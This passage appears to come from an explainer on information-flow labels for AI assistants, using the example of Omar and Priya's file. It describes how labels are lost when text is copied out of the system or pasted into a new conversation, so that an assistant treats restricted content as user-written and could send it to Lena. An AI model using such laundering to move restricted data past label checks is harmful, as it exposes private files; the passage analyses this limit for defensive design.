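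Labels also don't follow text out of the system. Omar is allowed to read the summary of Priya's file, so the assistant shows it to him. He can then paste it into another company's chatbot or read it aloud over the phone, without the label, which exists only as a record in his company's software. *Agent libOS* likewise does not claim to "control a recipient after delivery".

Copying can remove a label even if the text returns to the same system. Costa and colleagues treat users' messages as public by default. If Omar pasted the summary into a new conversation, the assistant would treat it as something he had written and could send it to Lena. The company could apply the restrictions of every file Omar has opened to everything he types, but then he could email very few people.
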